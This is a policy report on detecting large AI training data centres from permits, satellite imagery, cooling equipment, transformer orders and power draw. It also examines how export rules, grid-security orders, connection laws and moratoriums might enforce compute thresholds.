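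| Construction seen from above | Anyone with satellite images | One to 3.6 years | Location, number of buildings, progress |
| Customs record | Customs agency | Probably weeks to months | Type and value of equipment, importer |
| Installed chillers | Anyone with sharp satellite images | About a month in one case | Cooling capacity, and so approximate power |
| Energisation | Utility | None, or a few weeks | Date, power supplied, customer |
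| Power draw | Utility or on-site plant operator | None | Actual consumption |

Estimates of the total time differ partly because they start from different points. Knuhtsen and colleagues say a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, whereas Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation for the sites Epoch AI tracks. Officials who watch land sales and grid applications therefore get more warning than those who rely on satellite images, but many of the projects they see will never be built, as the speculative requests in Texas show.

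The names on early records can also mislead. A company called Acoma, LLC applied for the air permits for Oracle's campus in New Mexico, and Green Chile Ventures signed the agreement for the campus's gas pipeline. Knuhtsen and colleagues think Green Chile Ventures is probably an Oracle subsidiary. A search for only Oracle's name might have missed both records.

Air permits are often the most detailed public record. Data centres normally need them because their diesel backup generators pollute the air, and Epoch AI finds that the applications often include other details, such as blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner. One of the New Mexico applications listed 34 gas turbines. The state received it in November 2025, and the developer then planned to start operating at the end of 2026. That gave officials about a year's notice on the developer's schedule, or more than three years if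 SemiAnalysis is right that the first power will come in 2029.

A permit shows what a developer is allowed to build, but not always what it builds. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

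An equipment order is stronger evidence that a project is serious, because the buyer has usually paid a large deposit, but normally only the buyer and the manufacturer know about it. Customs officials can see equipment that comes from abroad, as most American power transformers do, but the customs record may name a broker as the importer. Several American companies now act as brokers for Chinese manufacturers, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

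Chillers are a late sign of progress because crews install them when a building is nearly ready. At the Nebius campus in New Jersey, satellite images showed the first batch going onto the roof in September 2025, and SemiAnalysis dates the first 25 MW of capacity to about October. SemiAnalysis worked out that date from the chillers, so the apparent month's notice does not test how reliable they are as a sign.

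The utility knows exactly when it energises a site and how much power it supplies, but it may not tell the public. Memphis's city-owned utility announced in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW, 142 MW of it through a new substation, and that it expected to supply another 150 MW that autumn. The Federation of American Scientists had estimated the capacity of the substation serving this second stage at about 150 MW, because it looked about as large as one whose capacity the utility had already published.

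### How analysts combine the traces

Epoch AI's tracking begins with news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Its analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by the combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. Images work best once another source has narrowed the search. For example, after a newspaper reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of one county and recognised the buildings because they resembled Amazon's at a site in Indiana.

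The analysts then estimate the power of the computing equipment from the heat that the cooling equipment can remove:

**computing power in MW = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The number and size of a cooling unit's fans indicate its capacity. Some of that capacity is overhead for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 MW of heat. The water flow in a permit for the building converts to about 212 MW.

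To estimate a site's computing capacity from its power, Epoch AI needs to know which chips the site contains. Where it has no direct information, it uses its estimates of which chips the owner has bought and assumes they go into service about three months after the sale.

Epoch AI's cooling model gave almost exact estimates in the two cases where the true cooling capacity was available. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data and some of the reference values are themselves estimates. Product specifications suggest that the error could be as large as a factor of two in either direction.

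Identifying the wrong kind of cooling can lead to much larger errors. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, and so first estimated its power at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings are hard to assess because they have no obvious fans outside.

Using several sources reduces the risk of such mistakes. Stargate's Abilene campus is one of the best-documented sites in the world, and Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building there, some from direct reports and others from its own models of the cooling and chips. The estimates still ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

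SemiAnalysis uses a wider range of sources. Its software monitors thousands of local, state and utility websites, and its staff order satellite images of particular sites on particular days, visit sites and ask regulators for documents that aren't online. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest stage once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a power source and approved permits.

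SemiAnalysis also tracks the equipment itself, linking more than 550 suppliers to over 6,000 facilities. This is probably the closest any private company comes to the view of the supply chain that a regulator would want. However, the firm does not publish its full method or an independent test of it.

Comparing traces can also reveal when a developer claims more progress than it has made. In April 2025, the developer Khazna said that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

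These methods are weaker at identifying who uses a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 237 MW of computing equipment and lists Google as the chips' owner, but lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user. This uncertainty matters more at rented sites, where a cloud company owns the chips and may keep its agreement with an AI developer secret.

### Working out what an order is for

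A regulator with access to manufacturers' order books would still have to work out which transformers were for AI campuses. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of orders for large transformers are for AI campuses, and that a delivery address beside a planned data centre appears in 80 percent of those orders and 5 percent of the rest. Finding such an address on an order would raise the probability that it was for an AI campus from 5 percent to about 46 percent.

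Out of 2,000 orders, 100 are for AI campuses, and 80 of those have the sign. Of the other 1,900 orders, 95 also have it. So 80 of the 175 orders with the sign, or 46 percent, are for AI campuses. Although the sign is a good one, most of the matches are other orders because there are so many more of them.

Now suppose the regulator finds a second, independent sign, such as an order for several identical units, in 60 percent of AI orders and 5 percent of the rest. About 48 of the 80 AI orders have both signs, compared with about 5 of the 95 others, so the chance rises to 91 percent. The same calculation works for any number of independent signs:

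**new odds = old odds × share of AI orders with the sign ÷ share of other orders with the sign**

The odds start at 5 to 95. The first sign multiplies them by 16 and the second by 12, which brings them to about 10 to 1.

In practice, the two signs would probably not be independent. A company building an ordinary cloud data centre might also order several identical transformers for delivery beside a planned data centre. If 30 percent of the non-AI orders with the first sign also had the second, an order with both signs would have only a 63 percent chance of being an AI order. Requiring both signs would also miss 52 of the 100 AI orders.

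The evidence is much weaker when a utility orders the transformer for its own substation, because the order names the utility and the delivery address may reveal nothing about the final user. Suppose the first sign appears in only 10 percent of utility orders for AI campuses and in 5 percent of other utility orders. If AI campuses again account for 5 percent of all orders, an order with the sign has just under a 10 percent chance of being for an AI campus.

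The absence of the sign could be more misleading. When it is absent, the chance falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent for a direct order but stays close to 5 percent for a utility order. A regulator who treated both kinds of order alike would wrongly rule out many utility orders.

Utilities can solve much of this problem because they know which customer's application led them to order the equipment. A regulator could ask them to match each order to an interconnection request. That would work well for substations that serve one campus, like those in Memphis, but less well for transformers that strengthen the grid for many customers.

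### What the equipment does not show

Even if officials could match an order to a site perfectly, they would learn only how much computing the site could do. The same transformers can supply power for training a new model, answering users' requests or running ordinary cloud services. According to Sastry and colleagues, most large data centres contain general-purpose hardware rather than AI supercomputers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that more than 80 percent of data-centre power went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen since and is likely to be much lower at the sites Epoch AI tracks.

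Power draw is the only trace in the table that reflects use directly. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that inspectors could measure the electricity reaching a data centre and estimate the FLOP from it. A government could get the data from meters or, for a site in another country, by spying on the grid. Wasil and colleagues caution that such rough measurements may reveal only large violations, and that researchers still need better ways to convert energy into FLOP.

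A meter would show whether the 216 MW site in the earlier example was running at full power or half empty. It would not remove the tenfold uncertainty about how much computation that power supported, or show how the owner divided up the work. If the site ran at full power for 100 days, the reading would be consistent with one training run of 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten runs a tenth of that size, or no training at all.

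The pattern of power consumption might help distinguish training from answering users' requests, because a service with many users should not produce the sharp swings in demand typical of training. But the energy storage in NVIDIA's newer racks smooths those swings, and an owner trying to hide training could add batteries or run other work at the same time. Scher and Thiergart think classifying work by its power consumption would probably be difficult if a government were trying to conceal it. They consider it more feasible if inspectors have temporary access to the code, which would let them learn the power patterns of known kinds of work.

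Network traffic may be a better guide to whether a site trains models or serves users. Sastry and colleagues point out that computers serving users need a constant internet connection, whereas those used for training typically read data stored on site. An inspector would need information from the data centre's operator to see this difference, since the electrical equipment doesn't show it.

On-site generation creates another gap, because a site with its own turbines may take little or no power through the utility's meter. Officials would then need readings from the generators or records of gas deliveries. Wasil and colleagues also list placing a data centre inside a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring.

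Customs data has a similar limit. Wasil and colleagues propose looking for a sudden rise in a region's imports of AI chips beyond what its declared data centres need. This works less well for transformers, because new power stations, factories and ordinary grid repairs need them too. A surge in transformer imports would be a reason to look more closely at a region but weak evidence of a secret training site. Customs data would also miss transformers made domestically, just as it misses domestically made chips.

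Each method's usefulness depends on the size of the site. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rate methods of finding AI chips under a proposed treaty. For checks between countries, they judge power monitoring and satellite images very useful for groups of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 1,000, they give power monitoring no rating and consider images only somewhat useful. Mandatory reporting gets the top rating even for 16 chips. These ratings are judgements, not test results, and mandatory reporting works only if owners comply or someone can check their reports.

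Based on Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, 10,000 would need about 12 MW. The same computing capacity in Blackwell chips needs less than 9 MW, so each generation of chips makes a given amount of computing harder to detect from its power demand. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips themselves.

### What developers already have to report

The US federal reporting requirement that came closest to filling these gaps ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The order, issued in October 2023, required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters, as Sastry and colleagues describe. Its initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, and the 100,000 Blackwell chips in the earlier example would reach two and a half times that. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to collect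 regular reports but had not completed it when the order was revoked.

The remaining American duties mostly concern pollution and the grid. Developers have to describe their generators to environmental agencies and their expected demand to utilities. The Texas law that introduced the $100,000 study fee also requires large users to tell the utility if they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state, which should help officials remove duplicates from the queue. None of these duties requires a developer to say whether it will train AI models.

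The European Union collects more information about data centres. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires annual reports from those with at least 500 kW of computing equipment, enough for fewer than 300 Blackwell chips. The reports include the site's owner, installed power and energy consumption. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The reports cover the previous year, so they give no warning of a new site, and the public sees only combined figures.

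EU law also covers use, through a separate duty on AI developers. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission could in principle check that notice against the capacity of the site where the developer trained the model, but the largest training sites are in the United States, where the EU's data-centre reporting rules do not apply.

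Neither the United States nor the EU appears to require makers of transformers, switchgear or turbines to report the end user for each order. Customs declarations name the importer, and listed manufacturers sometimes announce large contracts, as Hyosung did with its order from Ørsted. For most domestic orders, a regulator would have to ask the manufacturer or the utility who the end user is.

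## Powers governments already hold over grid equipment and connections

Governments can already block some purchases of grid equipment and refuse or limit some connections to the grid. They created these powers to protect the grid or to manage disputes over land and electricity bills, not to enforce rules on AI training. The table compares the main powers.

| Power | Purpose | Trigger | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
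| Executive Order 14421 (US, 2026) | Keep risky foreign equipment out of the grid | Energy secretary's findings about the supplier and the risk | Slow: rules due four months after the order |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) (US) | Keep electricity flowing in an emergency | A shortage or other emergency | Immediate but temporary |
| Senate Bill 6 (Texas, 2025) | Deter speculative requests and prevent blackouts | A request for 75 MW or more, or a grid emergency | Months for a request, minutes in an emergency |
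| Moratoriums (US states and localities) | Gain time to write rules on land, water and bills | A vote or an executive decision | Often months to pass, then immediate |
| Connection policy (Ireland, 2021) | Protect the electricity supply | A data centre's application | When the grid company decides on the application |

### What Executive Order 14421 covers

President Trump signed the order on 26 August 2026, declaring a national emergency over foreign equipment in the grid. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) cites the growth of data centres and AI as one reason an attack on the grid would now do more damage. The order is therefore meant to protect the power supply of AI sites, not to restrict it. Its Federal Register number is 14421, but several law firms call it 14420, the number the White House first printed.

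The order covers equipment for the bulk-power system, meaning the transmission network and the power stations that keep it reliable. This includes lines of 69,000 volts or more but not local distribution. The law firm Pillsbury points out that American reliability standards usually start at 100,000 volts, so the order reaches some smaller substations that those standards leave out. The list includes much of what a training site needs: substation transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers, turbines, backup generators, batteries and some uninterruptible power supplies. The order applies only to listed items, and medium-voltage switchgear is not among them.

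The Department of Energy (DOE) has yet to decide how far the list applies to training sites. The order covers items used in the grid's own substations, control rooms and power stations. A training site's substation usually connects at well above 69,000 volts, but it serves a single customer, so it may not count as part of the transmission network. Generators at an off-grid site are even less likely to count. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, warns of significant uncertainty for data-centre developers trying to build quickly.

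### What the energy secretary has to find

Under the order, a purchase becomes illegal only if the energy secretary makes one finding about the supplier and another about the risk. The National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026) describes the order as "not an immediate blanket ban on foreign electrical equipment".

The finding about the supplier is that a "Covered Foreign Entity" is involved in the equipment or in one of its critical components, software or services. The term means a country under a US arms embargo or sanctions, or anyone its government controls or has jurisdiction over. According to *Trump bulk power equipment ban sparks industry pushback* (Bonner, 2026), there are 24 such countries, of which China matters most. The secretary can add others.

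The secretary must also find that the purchase poses an undue risk of sabotage, supply disruption, or catastrophic damage to infrastructure or the economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security. Because supply disruption counts, even a transformer with no digital parts could pose such a risk. Before deciding, the secretary must coordinate with the White House budget office and consult three other departments and the Director of National Intelligence.

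Suppose a developer orders three similar transformers from factories in China, Mexico and Virginia. The Chinese one meets the condition about the supplier, so the secretary would only have to find that it poses a risk. The Mexican one meets the condition only if a critical component, perhaps the tap changer, comes from a Chinese supplier. The one from Virginia seems to fall outside the ban on new purchases, even with the same tap changer, because the ban applies to equipment made outside the United States.

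Chinese transformers are a small share of American transformer imports by value, while South Korea, Mexico and Canada together supply 48 percent. How the ban treats components could therefore matter more than how it treats finished Chinese transformers. According to UA.News' *Rystad* (2026), which relays a Rystad Energy analysis, DOE's definition of a Covered Foreign Entity may decide whether the ban extends to South Korean and Mexican manufacturers that use Chinese-controlled parts or capital.

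### Orders in progress and equipment already installed

The ban applies to transactions that began after 26 August 2026, and a transaction can be a purchase, an import or an installation. A buyer who ordered a Chinese transformer in June 2025 for delivery in December 2027 may therefore still be at risk. If DOE treats the import as a separate transaction, the ban would apply because the import will have begun after that date, and an earlier contract or permit gives no exemption. The buyer would then have to order another transformer and join the queue again.

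The secretary can also direct when and how a pending transaction must end. The order applies this power to transactions prohibited under its section 1, although the prohibitions are in section 2. This is probably a drafting mistake, but a buyer challenging such a direction in court might well raise it.

After making the same findings, the secretary can impose conditions on equipment that owners acquired or installed before the order, ranging from identifying and monitoring it to disconnecting or removing it. Before ordering a disconnection or removal, the secretary must consider reliability, safety and the availability of secure replacements. With waits of more than two years for a large transformer, a lack of replacements may rule out quick removals. Clifford Chance's *US power grid supply chain restrictions* (2026) notes that the order does not guarantee compensation, or extra time to meet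 federal deadlines, for projects that have to replace equipment.

DOE can license a transaction that would otherwise be illegal, or approve it if the parties take steps to reduce the risk. It can also publish a list of pre-qualified vendors and equipment. Buyers who used the list would avoid a case-by-case review, but the secretary could still block a purchase from a listed vendor.

### Why the order does not reach AI training

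The order is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict transactions in response to an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad (Baker McKenzie, 2026). According to the National Law Review, the order is closer to what IEEPA expressly allows than the tariffs the Supreme Court rejected earlier in 2026 were. Any legal challenge will probably depend on how DOE applies the order, including how broadly it defines the covered entities and risks, according to the same publication.

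Neither of the secretary's findings concerns what the buyer does with its computers. An American developer that broke a limit on training could therefore keep buying transformers from Virginia. The order could also block a Chinese transformer for a hospital that had broken no rule. DOE might be able to block a rule-breaking developer's Chinese equipment on grid-security grounds, but using the order to punish training would likely lead to a lawsuit. To stop American developers that break AI rules from buying the equipment, Congress would probably have to pass a law making compliance a condition of purchase.

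### Waiting for DOE's rules

DOE took comments from 9 September to 9 October, according to Mayer Brown (2026). It must publish its rules by 24 December 2026. In early November the rules were still pending, and Bonner reported that no transaction would be barred until DOE made its findings. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm Bonner cites, thinks DOE could choose anything from a list of approved vendors to orders to remove equipment already in service.

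Equipment that buyers order in September is legal for now, but DOE could ban its import or installation before it arrives. One source told Bonner that companies did not know how far back the requirements would apply to existing projects. Many commenters asked DOE to build on the grid's existing cybersecurity standards instead of writing new ones.

Industry groups mostly support the order's aim but dispute its method. The manufacturers' association NEMA praised the order in T&D World's *Trump Blocks Some Foreign-Made Grid Equipment in US, Citing National Emergency* (2026). *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* (Walton, 2026) reports that other manufacturers wanted clearer rules for software, whose country of origin can be hard to establish. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) found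 the same split in November. The companies and groups that commented said DOE should judge equipment by what it does, not where it comes from, and that the restrictions threatened investment.

The largest early effect may be on batteries. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects delays to many grid-scale storage projects and the cancellation of some that are uneconomic without cheap Chinese imports, according to Utility Dive, but does not estimate how many. Four battery plants have opened in the United States this year, which should soften the effect over time. Chinese companies supplied about 40 percent of American inverters in 2025 from factories in India and Southeast Asia. The order could apply to those factories because its coverage depends on who controls a supplier as well as where the equipment was made.

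pv magazine (2026) reports that Levona reopened its procurement process to qualify alternative suppliers because the rules had changed, not because the equipment had become worse. Levona may not have switched suppliers, but its response suggests that a ban can affect purchasing before officials block any purchase.

### What happened to the 2020 order

Trump had tried a similar measure in his first term. Executive Order 13920, of 1 May 2020, declared an emergency over equipment from "foreign adversaries" and moved to ban its unrestricted import or use, as Morgan Lewis' *President Orders Restrictions on Import and Use of Foreign Power Equipment* (2020) describes. DOE had 150 days, until late September, to write the rules. On 5 October, an official told Power Magazine, for its article *Mixed Reactions on Looming DOE NOPR for Bulk Power System Security*, that a proposal would come later that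 autumn and that the department was still reviewing 98 comments. The magazine called the uncertainty about what companies could buy "crippling".

DOE issued its first ban under the executive order on 17 December 2020, more than seven months after the order itself. This prohibition order covered only certain Chinese equipment, including large transformers and circuit breakers, for utilities that supplied critical defence sites. It took effect on 16 January 2021. Four days later, President Biden suspended the executive order for 90 days, which also suspended the prohibition. DOE revoked the prohibition in April, so Baker McKenzie's description of it as "existing" is out of date.

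Norton Rose Fulbright's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* concludes that the 2020 order was unclear about what was illegal and that the government never fully implemented it. Its main effect was probably to make buyers cautious for several months. According to Utility Dive's *Utilities to DOE*, the utilities' trade group, the Edison Electric Institute, warned that new DOE directives could affect the market for critical equipment and thereby day-to-day reliability.

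The 2026 order might last longer, because more than two years of Trump's term remain. DOE also has its earlier work to build on. But the order covers much more equipment, and its 120-day deadline is shorter than the one DOE missed in 2020. The 2020 order suggests that a president can create a power over equipment in a day, but that officials may need most of a year to use it and the next president can end it almost at once.

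### Federal power over connections

By contrast, Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary require temporary connections and the generation or delivery of electricity in an emergency, as a DOE rule in the Federal Register (2018) sets out. The secretary can act immediately. In 2025, DOE used the power to keep a Michigan coal plant open past its planned closure. Because the section is meant for ordering supply, it would be a poor basis for cutting off a training site solely for breaking an AI rule.

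In normal times, federal officials have less control over whether a utility connects a large customer. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) gave six regional grid operators 60 days to justify their rules for large users or propose changes. The trade magazine ENR reports that FERC did not claim authority in its orders over retail electricity service, which states regulate. The consultant Rob Gramlich told the magazine that the orders go "right up to the line" of FERC's jurisdiction. To refuse a connection to a developer that broke AI rules, the federal government would probably need a new law or the state's cooperation.

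### Texas Senate Bill 6 and the August pause

Texas has more detailed rules for large connections than most states. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to users requesting 75 MW or more, so it would cover the 216 MW site in the earlier example. The developer must prove site control, pay the study fee and disclose its backup generators. If the developer wants to take power directly from an existing power station, state regulators have 180 days to decide whether to approve the arrangement, refuse it or impose conditions.

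The law also lets the grid operator reduce a site's power in an emergency. For most large users that connect after 2025, the utility must arrange in advance a way to cut their demand when a power shortage forces the grid to disconnect customers. Before the shortage reaches that point, the operator can tell some sites to reduce their demand or run their backup generators. These powers are the closest any of these laws comes to a remote switch for a training site, but they apply only during an electricity shortage.

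Texas could use these provisions against a developer that broke AI rules only if its legislature made such a breach a reason to refuse or cut power. The legislature would also have to decide who determines whether a developer has broken the rules, because neither the utility nor the grid operator has any reason to know how a customer trains its models.

Texas already restricts some companies because of who controls them. Its Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act focuses on remote access to critical infrastructure by companies tied to countries such as China. Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026) finds the act narrower than Executive Order 14421, which covers the use of grid equipment more generally. Both measures concern infrastructure security, not what a data centre computes.

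In August 2026, the Texas governor announced a pause on approvals for large grid connections. Construction of Microsoft's building in Abilene still began in October, so the pause either did not cover that project or no longer applied by then. A halt to new approvals has little effect on sites that already have permission, which makes it a weak tool against the sites closest to opening.

### State and local moratoriums

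A moratorium stops new data centres for a set period or until officials have written new rules. It is simple to apply because officials don't need to make a finding about a particular developer, but it delays companies that follow every AI rule as long as those that follow none.

In 2026, Maine's legislature passed a bill to halt new data centres of 20 MW or more statewide until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. She supported a pause in principle but objected that the bill made no exception for a project in the town of Jay that had local support. Her objection suggests that a broad ban may need exemptions to become law, though each exemption allows more construction during the pause.

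Fox Business' *Trump order could force US utilities to replace foreign power equipment* links to coverage of a pause on AI data centres in New York. Local zoning bans are more common and have already stopped some projects. Councils can usually act faster than state legislatures because they control zoning. But their authority covers only land use within their boundaries, so a developer can move to the next county. The state would have to give a local government the power to regulate AI training itself, and even then the local government would struggle to check what happened inside the building.

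### Ireland's connection policy

Ireland has used its electricity regulator to limit data centres without passing a new law. In November 2021, the regulator told the country's grid companies to consider, for each data centre application, whether the site was in an area short of grid capacity, whether it could generate or store enough power on site to match its demand, and whether it could reduce its demand on request. The result in and around Dublin was close to a moratorium. In December 2025, the regulator replaced these instructions with a policy that allows new connections but requires large data centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand.

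Unlike a moratorium, this approach gave officials discretion over individual sites. It also worked for several years, perhaps because data centres wanted to be near Dublin and had few other places to connect. But the regulator's role is to protect the security of the electricity supply. Refusing a connection because of a developer's AI training would fall outside that role unless the Irish parliament changed it.

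### A rule written for computing power

The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued a more direct rule in November 2026. It covers chips and related equipment bound for data centres anywhere in the world, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows the data centre will give a company with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts to provide that access.

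BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. In 16-bit arithmetic, a Blackwell chip scores about 40,000 (2,500 × 16), so 300 of them would reach the threshold and need about 0.65 MW. Texas's law begins to apply at 75 MW, which could power nearly 35,000 of these chips.

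The rule governs foreign companies' access to computing power and does not limit how much an American developer may train. However, unlike Executive Order 14421 and the connection laws, it applies based on the chips and the customer. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, and an exporter must treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign before shipping.

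## How a compute rule could be enforced through equipment and grid connection

A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a legal duty applies. A government that wanted to enforce one through transformers and grid connections would find few published plans to copy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Five of the proposals include monitoring of power consumption, but the review lists no control on the sale of electrical equipment in any of them. The nearest idea comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which suggests that data-centre suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden sites, though these records would not stop a site from opening.

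### A scheme in five steps

The scheme below combines published ideas with steps that are only illustrations.

| Step | What happens | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Manufacturers report large orders and their end users | Illustration |
| Registration | Owners register sites above a set power | Adapted from proposals to register chips |
| Energisation | The utility supplies power only to registered sites | Illustration |
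| Inspection | Inspectors check what the chips are doing | Published proposals |
| Penalty: withheld delivery or refused connection | The developer cannot expand or open a site | Illustration |
| Penalty: disconnection | The site loses power | Published, as a last resort |

Two American proposals resemble parts of it. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction and upgrading of data centres nationwide. A law firm's summary, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), says the bill defines the sites it covers by their power demand. The bill's text, in the Office of Senator Sanders' *AI Data Center Moratorium*, cites calls to pause the training of the most powerful models, so its aims include limiting AI itself, unlike those of most local moratoriums. Like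 those moratoriums, it would not single out developers that break a rule.

The other proposal comes from AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk*, which recommends that local governments put a binding clause in their energy approvals. The clause would let the city reduce or temporarily cut a data centre's power in an emergency, such as a heatwave, to protect residents' electricity supply. A legislature could write a similar clause for breaches of a compute rule, though cities may need the cooperation of utilities or state regulators to use it.

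### Reporting orders without delaying other buyers

A manufacturer's report would give the number and rating of the transformers, the delivery date and address, and the end user. If a utility placed the order, the report would name the customer whose application led to it. The reporting limit should apply to the combined total ordered for one site, or a developer could avoid it by buying several smaller transformers from different factories.

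One objection is that factories, hospitals and utilities need the same equipment. In the earlier illustration, 80 orders for AI campuses had a delivery address beside a planned data centre, but so did 95 other orders. A regulator that held every order with such an address would therefore delay more orders for other uses than for AI campuses.

The harm depends mainly on when the regulator makes its checks. Buyers wait an average of 128 weeks for a transformer, so a two-month check that starts when the buyer places the order should delay nobody, because the factory would not have started work. Holding a finished transformer is more expensive. On Virginia Transformer Corp's terms, a 44-day hold on a unit like the one Geneva, Illinois, bought for $1.16 million would cost about $54,000 in storage and handling, and the buyer would have to manage without the transformer in the meantime. The law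 could prevent most of this harm by letting manufacturers deliver any order the regulator had not objected to within, say, 60 days.

Sastry and colleagues recommend that compute governance exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. A reporting threshold of 50 MVA per site would achieve much of this, because a hospital usually needs only a few megawatts. Large factories and utilities would still have to report. If the government lowered the threshold to cover smaller training runs, hospitals and universities would have to report too.

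Blocking an AI developer's purchase should not lengthen anyone else's wait, just as a cancelled order would not, but a rush of orders before the rule takes effect could. In the earlier example of a market that makes 500 transformers a year, 100 extra orders would add more than two months to the wait for new buyers.

### Legal thresholds in megawatts

A 100-day training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, needs about 1,300 Blackwell chips and just under 3 MW by the opening section's formula, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 35 percent utilisation. A run of the same length at 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's laws on frontier AI developers, takes ten times as much power. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP. The table gives the power for a 100-day run at each level. It includes figures for 8-bit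 arithmetic, which most frontier training runs probably use, and assumes 2.5 kW per Rubin chip.

| Training compute | Where the threshold appears | Blackwell, 16-bit | Blackwell, 8-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 2.9 MW | 1.4 MW | 0.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York laws | 29 MW | 14 MW | 4.7 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Bans in two proposals | 290 MW | 140 MW | 47 MW |

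Records of large transformers could therefore identify only sites capable of runs far above the lowest legal thresholds. A 100 MVA transformer delivers about 95 MW. With Blackwell chips and 16-bit arithmetic, that is enough for 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or 33 times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and three times the American thresholds of 10²⁶. With Rubin chips and 8-bit arithmetic, it is enough for about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 200 times the EU threshold. A developer could pass any of these thresholds at a site with no large transformer.

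A 10²⁷ FLOP training run on Blackwell chips in 16-bit arithmetic would need only 78 MW if it lasted a year instead of 100 days, and one large transformer could supply that.

The regulator would also have to allow for chips that do not exist yet when judging an order. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's trends for the largest sites imply that it doubles in about two years. At these rates, the computation available from each megawatt would grow two- to threefold during a 128-week wait for a transformer. An order that seemed enough for 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when placed might support about 10²⁷ FLOP by the time the transformer arrived.

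A limit on computing speed would be easier to enforce through electrical equipment than a limit on total FLOP, because transformers restrict the rate of computation. One of the eight proposals would ban speeds above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. That corresponds to 40,000 Blackwell chips, which need 86 MW, or nearly all the capacity of one 100 MVA transformer. The conversion from speed to power still depends on the chip and the number format, but not on utilisation or the length of the run.

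Site registration could start at a much lower power than order reporting. It would have to start below 5 MW to include every site capable of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days on Rubin chips. A lower threshold would require more sites to register. According to Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimates, 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 MW. Most of them probably do no frontier training.

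Owners who fail to register small sites are also harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below. At around 1 MW, a data centre can use the same kind of rooftop chillers as a hospital or hotel. They caution that the 10 MW figure rests on a single analysis, so a government with better sources might find smaller sites.

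### From registration to disconnection

The utility would need only a valid registration number before it switched on a site's power, and would not have to judge how the customer trains its models. A site with its own generators could open without the utility, so the regulator would need a similar condition in the permit for those generators.

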